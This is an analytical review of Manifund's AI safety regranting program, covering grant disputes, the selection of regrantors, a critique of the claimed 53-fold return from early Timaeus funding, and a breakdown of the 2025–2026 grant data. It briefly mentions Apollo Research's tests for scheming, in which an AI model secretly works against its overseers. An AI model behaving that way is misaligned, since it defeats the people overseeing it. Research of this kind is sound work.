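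Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion because the magazine it funded, AI Frontiers, had been out for only a couple of weeks. He thought his earlier grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models would make a better example, since it was similar and had had time to prove itself. Two weeks is too short to judge a magazine, but Richardson objected to a regrantor funding his own organization, which Hendrycks had also done with the earlier grant. That grant's success does show that such grants can produce something useful, and Richardson conceded that if AI Frontiers did well, how it was funded might come to seem unimportant. Manifund's 2026 *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists both grants to Hendrycks's credit.

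**SaferAI** works on AI risk management and had published ratings of how well the leading companies do it. Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced to manage its rapid growth, in which case more money would not help much until they had more capacity. Gleave replied that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any traction in the European Union and the only one he could think of in France. He added that it could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

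Gleave's argument is stronger. Regranting is supposed to reach projects that the largest funder misses, and a group that cannot take that funder's money is a clear example. Richardson answered only that SaferAI had several other backers. The worry about SaferAI's leaders came mostly from Gleave's comments and from the group's own proposal, which Richardson praised for its frank account of how the project might fail. Public explanations give reviewers reasoning to assess, but they also make a regrantor who admits doubts easier to criticize than one who keeps quiet.

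### Four warning signs

Chen noted that the three poor fits were all grants of $100,000 or more to established organizations that already had plenty of money, and that each came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. He offered these traits as warning signs for regrantors, and for Manifund in designing future programs.

Chen then argued against applying any of these signs mechanically. Sometimes a regrantor is right to put their whole budget into one grant, and an organization with a good record may use another dollar better than a new one would. Most regrants come from a single regrantor, so that sign hardly separates good grants from bad. Busy people are often busy because they are competent and well connected. He concluded that it is "really hard to say".

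His caution seems right, because he drew the signs from three grants that Richardson had already picked out as poor fits and did not check how many good grants share them. Hendrycks's earlier grant, which Manifund counts as a success, was also large and came from one very busy regrantor. The signs are more useful as a reason to check a grant again before making it.

Asking for several regrantors also encourages funder chicken, where each waits for another to pay. Richardson would have felt better about the Epoch grant if others had joined in, as they had with Timaeus. But Chen recalled that regrantors had thought both Timaeus and Apollo Research were obviously good and still could not settle who should spend their budget on them. Waiting makes sense for each regrantor, who can use the money for something else if another funds the grant. But it delays the recipient, and regranting is supposed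 above all to save time.

Chen proposed that funders think like early investors, who are glad to get into a good project before others do. The comparison is limited because early regrantors don't make a profit as investors do, and gain at most a better reputation and perhaps a bigger budget. Becker described a more practical remedy in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He occasionally made small grants as a credible sign of interest, without endorsing the whole project, so that other funders had something to respond to.

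Gleave's account on the site gives some support to the sign about busy regrantors. He received a $400,000 budget in 2023 but made only two grants from it, worth $35,530, and the other $364,470 went back to Manifund in 2024. This seems to conflict with the staff's statement that he used up his budget in December 2023. Perhaps the full $400,000 was never available, since the budgets added up to more than the pool. His next budget was $225,000, and he had $122,898 of it left at some point before the SaferAI grant. That grant probably used most of the remaining money, and it came shortly before the next year's program began.

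### Choosing the 2025 regrantors

For 2025, Manifund had raised $2.25 million by the time it announced its first ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000:

- Joel Becker of METR
- Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize
- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research
- Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project
- Gavin Leech of Arb
- Lauren Mangla of Constellation
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind
- Richard Ngo, an independent researcher
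- Aidan O'Gara of Longview
- Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force

Staff looked first for taste, meaning a record of spotting good people and projects before others did. They compared this to hiring, and advised regrantors to "fund people, not projects". They looked next for capacity, a lesson from D's busy regrantors in 2023. Staff preferred people whose jobs already brought them potential grants, such as managers rather than researchers. Chen said Manifund was also spreading the money over more people and fields, with smaller budgets for each.

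The advice on grants changed too. Staff now wanted regrants to be "local, small & fast", typically $5,000 to $50,000 for someone in the regrantor's own network whom Open Philanthropy did not know about. An organization that had raised over $1 million could usually find money elsewhere. Staff wrote that they were less excited about Hubinger's grant to MATS than about his grants to the people he had mentored there. Becker had made much the same complaint about the large sums going to MATS and Apollo Research in 2023.

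Manifund also wanted regrantors to cover different fields, kinds of organization and places, naming San Francisco, Washington, London and China. This only partly answers the objection, raised at the launch, that the regrantors came from too narrow a circle. Many of the 2025 regrantors had first come to Manifund as grant recipients, including Besiroglu (through Epoch) and Hobbhahn (through Apollo Research). Staff knew their work, which is a good reason to trust them, but choosing past recipients is a less promising way to reach people whom the existing network would miss.

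Finally, staff mostly avoided people with easy access to other funds, since a Manifund budget would add little. They made an exception for O'Gara, already a grantmaker at Longview, because Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000 and might not want to endorse some projects publicly. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public list of regrants, shows no grants from O'Gara, Thiergart or Besiroglu in the 2025 program, although the regrantors together gave away $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. By 2026, staff had relaxed both rules, writing that even quite busy people could be great regrantors and inviting professional grantmakers to join.

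## 2026: the case from early successes, tested against the grant data

By 2026 the oldest regrants were about three years old, so staff could see what had become of the recipients. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund (2026) argued that the $143,000 four regrantors gave Timaeus in August 2023 had produced enough value to justify the cost of the whole program. Manifund then opened *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, its appeal for new budgets, with this claim.

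### A 53-fold return

In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, an organization that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant to that point. Manifund's staff asked what Timaeus's early donors would own if their gifts had been investments in a startup.

Manifund's staff credited Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution, or $32 million. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but staff chose a conservative share because Geoffrey Irving, from the institute, might deserve a lot of the credit. The $32 million is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, most of which came from a $455,000 SFF grant that autumn. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire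 regranting budget to date of $5.2 million.

Money raised can stand in for value here only because Manifund assumed the imaginary company sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was a fifth, the company was worth $3 million when it raised $600,000 in 2023 and $160 million when it raised $32 million in 2026. The second valuation is about 53 times the first whatever the fraction. Staff also treated all the gifts in one year as a single round of investment.

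Fairly small changes to these choices have a large effect on the answer. The first row below is Manifund's own figure, and the others come from applying its method to different inputs.

| Change to the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 13.6 percent of Resolution's grant | $5.2 million (break-even) |
| Count only the unconditional part of the grant | Just under $5.2 million |
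| Sell 20 percent of the company in each of three later rounds, diluting early holders | $3.9 million |
| Make both of the last two changes | $2.6 million |
| Treat the August 2023 money as its own round, with 20 percent sold in each of four later rounds | $13.1 million |

The third row is there because Resolution may never receive part of the money. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the researchers need, which leaves a base of $108 million.

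Dilution is the more serious omission. When a startup sells new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumed equal sales every year but did not reduce the early donors' holding to account for them. If the company sold a fifth in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the donors would keep about half of their original fraction (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), and the one grant would no longer cover the program. The grant would still cover it if each round sold less than about 12 percent.

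In the last row, the method favors Manifund even more than staff's own estimate did. SFF's grant came after the regrantors', and in a real startup the later investor would probably have paid a higher price. Staff grouped the grants together, which left out the advantage of being first that they wanted to demonstrate. Plausible answers run from $2.6 million to $13.1 million, so the $7.6 million is best read as an illustration.

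A year earlier, the same method would have valued the regrantors' stake at only about $840,000, based on Coefficient Giving's two 2025 grants to Timaeus, which totaled $3.5 million. One more decision by Coefficient Giving multiplied that value by nine. Resolution said the decision took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

### What later funding measures

The comparison to a startup is a more serious problem. Investors pay more for a company's shares when they expect more profit, and the profit eventually pays them back. A grant to a charity is money spent in the hope of a result. Resolution plans to use its $160 million to speed up alignment research, or to find out why alignment is hard. If the research achieves little, the loss will be $160 million. The grant is still decent evidence that a well-informed funder thinks highly of the team, which is useful in a field where results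 take years.

It also partly reflects how much money funders had. Resolution described AI safety funding as scaling up, so almost any surviving organization of the same age would have seen some of the 53-fold rise. Funders could also end up with less money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspected that the big funders' fortunes depend heavily on AI. One person he consulted reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had put the chance at 10 percent. In such a crash, the measured return on a 2023 grant would also collapse, even though what the recipient had achieved would be the same.

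The return also doesn't show that regranting works better than other ways of giving. By Manifund's method, SFF's $455,000 would have grown 53-fold too, to about $24 million, so the figure supports applying to SFF as much as it supports regranting.

The regrantors may have given projects a head start that SFF did not, and Richardson had claimed little more than that in 2025. Manifund replied, in effect, that months are valuable. *AI 2040*, a forecast, predicts that the leading AI company will be three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, so a safety project that starts three months earlier could matter a great deal. But a head start in 2023 helps at that later moment only if the project is still three months further along, and a team that later has $160 million may be limited by things other than time. The argument for speed is reasonable, but it supports a much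 smaller figure than $7.6 million, and nobody has tried to estimate that figure.

### Five more successes

The best evidence of a counterfactual effect comes from one of the smallest grants on the list. In October 2023, Joel Becker gave Robert Long $7,200 to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long had been unsure whether to ask even for a desk and access to AI models, a hesitation Becker found "preposterous" given Long's expertise. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out what Manifund called the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier model, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He might have founded Eleos anyway, but Becker believed that Long would not have approached any funder on his own.

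In July 2023, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch funded two projects in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Neuronpedia got $2,500, its first funding, and Joseph Bloom got $25,000 for six months of independent research. Bloom and Neuronpedia later worked together on tools that are now widely used. Bloom released a software library, SAE Lens, worked with Google DeepMind, and went on to lead model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Neuronpedia started as a game but became research infrastructure that Anthropic and DeepMind use. This supports the staff's advice to fund people rather than projects, since Neuronpedia succeeded with a different project from the one it first proposed.

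Dan Hendrycks's $190,000 grant paid consultants to help a PhD student and an undergraduate write questions on hazardous knowledge. The resulting test, WMDP, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cybersecurity. It became the standard test in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. This grant has the clearest product of any on the list, and a reviewer can judge it by whether researchers use WMDP, without considering how much funding followed.

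Staff called the $335,000 for Apollo Research less exciting because it came after $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Apollo has grown from eight people to about forty and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It also built the first empirical tests for scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against the people overseeing it. Manifund estimated that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026, for a return of roughly ten to one. By that measure the stake would be worth over $3 million, second only to Timaeus. Staff marked Apollo down based on whether the money was needed, which is a better test than their own return figure.

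The remaining success was ChinaTalk, which had received no outside money before its first regrant.

### How staff chose the list

Manifund had Claude rank all the regrants in hindsight, judged the results pretty good, and used its first five choices and its eighth in the appeal. Staff did not explain there why they skipped the sixth and seventh. A ranking based on public information will probably favor recipients who became well known, and it cannot establish what they would have done without the money. But unlike staff, Claude did not choose the grants or have to raise funds for the next ones. Chen co-funded Neuronpedia and Bloom, and Rachel Weinberg co-funded Timaeus.

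Staff justified the short list by arguing that giving is hits-based, so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." That reasoning holds if none of the failures did serious harm. But it also requires a measure of the good done, and the only measure for the grant it relies on most is later fundraising.

The six entries total about $740,000, roughly a seventh of everything regranted. Nearly all of that money had gone out by the end of January 2024, so readers can learn a good deal from the list about the first cohorts but almost nothing about the regrantors of 2024 and 2025, whom staff chose differently.

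### What the 2025 regrantors funded

The public list of grants provides a check that does not depend on anyone's choice of examples. In July 2026 Manifund counted 331 grants to 201 projects since the program began, totaling $5.1 million. The 2025 cycle, which ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, accounted for 146 of those grants and $2.0 million of the total.

Staff had asked for early grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Judging by the rounded amounts on the site, the median grant was about $6,500 and the average about $13,700. Only six of the 146 grants were above $50,000, but they accounted for about a third of the money. The five projects that received the most got $865,000 in total, or about 43 percent.

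| Project | From regrantors | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | Neel Nanda, $200,000 |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | Joel Becker, $150,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong and a conference venue | $135,000 | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each |
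| Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers | $115,000 | Richard Ngo, $100,000 |
| A feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | Gavin Leech, $97,000 |

The regrantors made grants of very different sizes. Ryan Kidd of MATS made 38 grants totaling about $215,000, none above $20,000 and many for travel or a single paper. Nanda gave nearly as much to Forethought in one grant. Most regrants were small, as staff had hoped, but most of the money went out in fairly large ones.

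Forethought was already established. Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000, wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own research. Nanda had asked it to apply, and regranting is supposed to encourage that kind of active searching. Bates thought it was short of money. Even so, five regrantors with different networks gave about 18 percent of the cycle's money to one organization whose work some of them already admired. They do not seem to have been playing funder chicken, where each funder waits for the others to give first, since all five grants came in February 2026.

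The case for Lightcone was that it had trouble getting money from the usual sources, as Mangla and Thomas Larsen both said. Gleave had given the same reason for supporting SaferAI. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone about half of his remaining budget, though he admitted that he had meant to fund individuals studying scheming. A regrantor who funds a familiar institution because he cannot find enough projects in the area he knows best is using very little of his special knowledge.

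Lyptus is closest to what staff asked for, although Becker's $150,000 grant was three times their suggested maximum. Lyptus was new, far from San Francisco, and needed money to keep going until larger funding arrived. Becker had assessed its leader before and took a second look, relying heavily on colleagues' opinions. The grant has two of Chen's four warning signs, a large amount and a single regrantor, which is another reason not to apply them mechanically.

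Mangla and Larsen also disclosed ties to Lightcone, which had been working with the organization that employed Mangla. Public explanations make such ties visible. In November 2026, Young (2026) repeated second-hand stories in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that groups of friends had put on a performance for the Future Fund's regrantors, and that one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. Chen doubted that keeping regrantors' names private had worked, and thought that the major errors had been failures to act. If he is right, a list of grants will miss most of the mistakes, because it leaves out projects that nobody funded.

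### Who else was paying

In 2026 Manifund also built Trace, a database of AI safety grants from many funders. Manifund compiles it from tax filings, funders' published lists and recipients' disclosures, and fills some gaps with its own guesses. AI assigns most of the labels describing what each grant supports, and staff warn that these may be wrong. For reviews of regrants, Trace is most useful for checking how much funding a recipient received from other sources.

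The Tarbell Center places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Three regrantors gave $27,500 in June 2026, about 0.1 percent of the total. Hobbhahn had good reason to admire Tarbell, because its journalists had interviewed him and he found that they had read the papers and made fewer mistakes than their senior colleagues. That was real private knowledge, but Tarbell barely needed the $10,000 he gave. Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, complained that Tarbell was trying too hard to attract money from outside its main funder.

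Hobbhahn published his recommendation in September 2025, but Manifund dates the grant to June 18, 2026, along with all the other regrants and several small donations. Presumably the offers became grants only when the proposal closed. The nine months did no harm to a well-funded center, but they are much longer than the week that Manifund advertises for its fastest grants.

The gap also makes it harder to tell when regrantors decided to spend. By recorded date, grants in the cycle's five quarters came to about $480,000, $260,000, $400,000, $582,000 and $261,000. The last quarter had 13 percent of the money, so the rush of December 2023 did not recur. Most of the peak in early 2026 was money for Forethought. Without it, that quarter would have been the lowest of the five.

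### Plans for the next regrantors

For 2026, Manifund proposed two sizes of program and asked donors to add 5 percent for its own costs. With $2 million, it could give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each and add to the budgets of those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it could give $200,000 to each of 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 to each of 20 others. Staff argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everyone knows of only a few good opportunities. Becker's experience in 2023 supports this, but he noticed that his returns fell after $10,000. By that reasoning, Manifund should give the extra money to new people before doubling anyone's budget.

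A follow-up post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, moved in this direction by naming 34 people. Manifund said that with $2 million it would like to give each of them $50,000, or $1.7 million in total. Fifteen were past regrantors, and four others (Hoogland, Long, Bloom and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk) had received early regrants. Staff wanted more people with unusual networks but listed only one under that heading, a college student on leave. They also invited professional grantmakers, who come across projects too small, strange or off-topic for their employers to fund.

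The post repeated the earlier goal of giving more money to people who have made good calls. Staff also wrote that they were happy with every past regrantor, except possibly Qualy the Lightbulb, the persona that had dropped out in 2023. If staff are happy with nearly everyone after three years, track records are little help in deciding who should get less.

The largest change was to let people regrant their own money. Many of the best regrantors had worked at AI companies, and Manifund's staff expected them to have more cash to give than before. Manifund set a minimum of $50,000 and offered to handle payments and legal agreements, including for individuals and young groups that most donor-advised funds (charitable giving accounts) won't support. Self-funded regrantors could also make loans and investments, with any proceeds returning to their accounts. Jueyan Zhang of the funder AISTOF had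 already arranged a $400,000 loan and two investments totaling $750,000.

No one has to judge these regrantors before they get a budget, and no unspent balance goes back to another donor. This avoids the problem that kept recurring in the reviews, but gives up the delegation that regranting was meant to provide. For the ordinary program, where donors still have to trust someone else's judgment, staff reported that many of the 34 had said yes, but not which ones or how much money they had raised.
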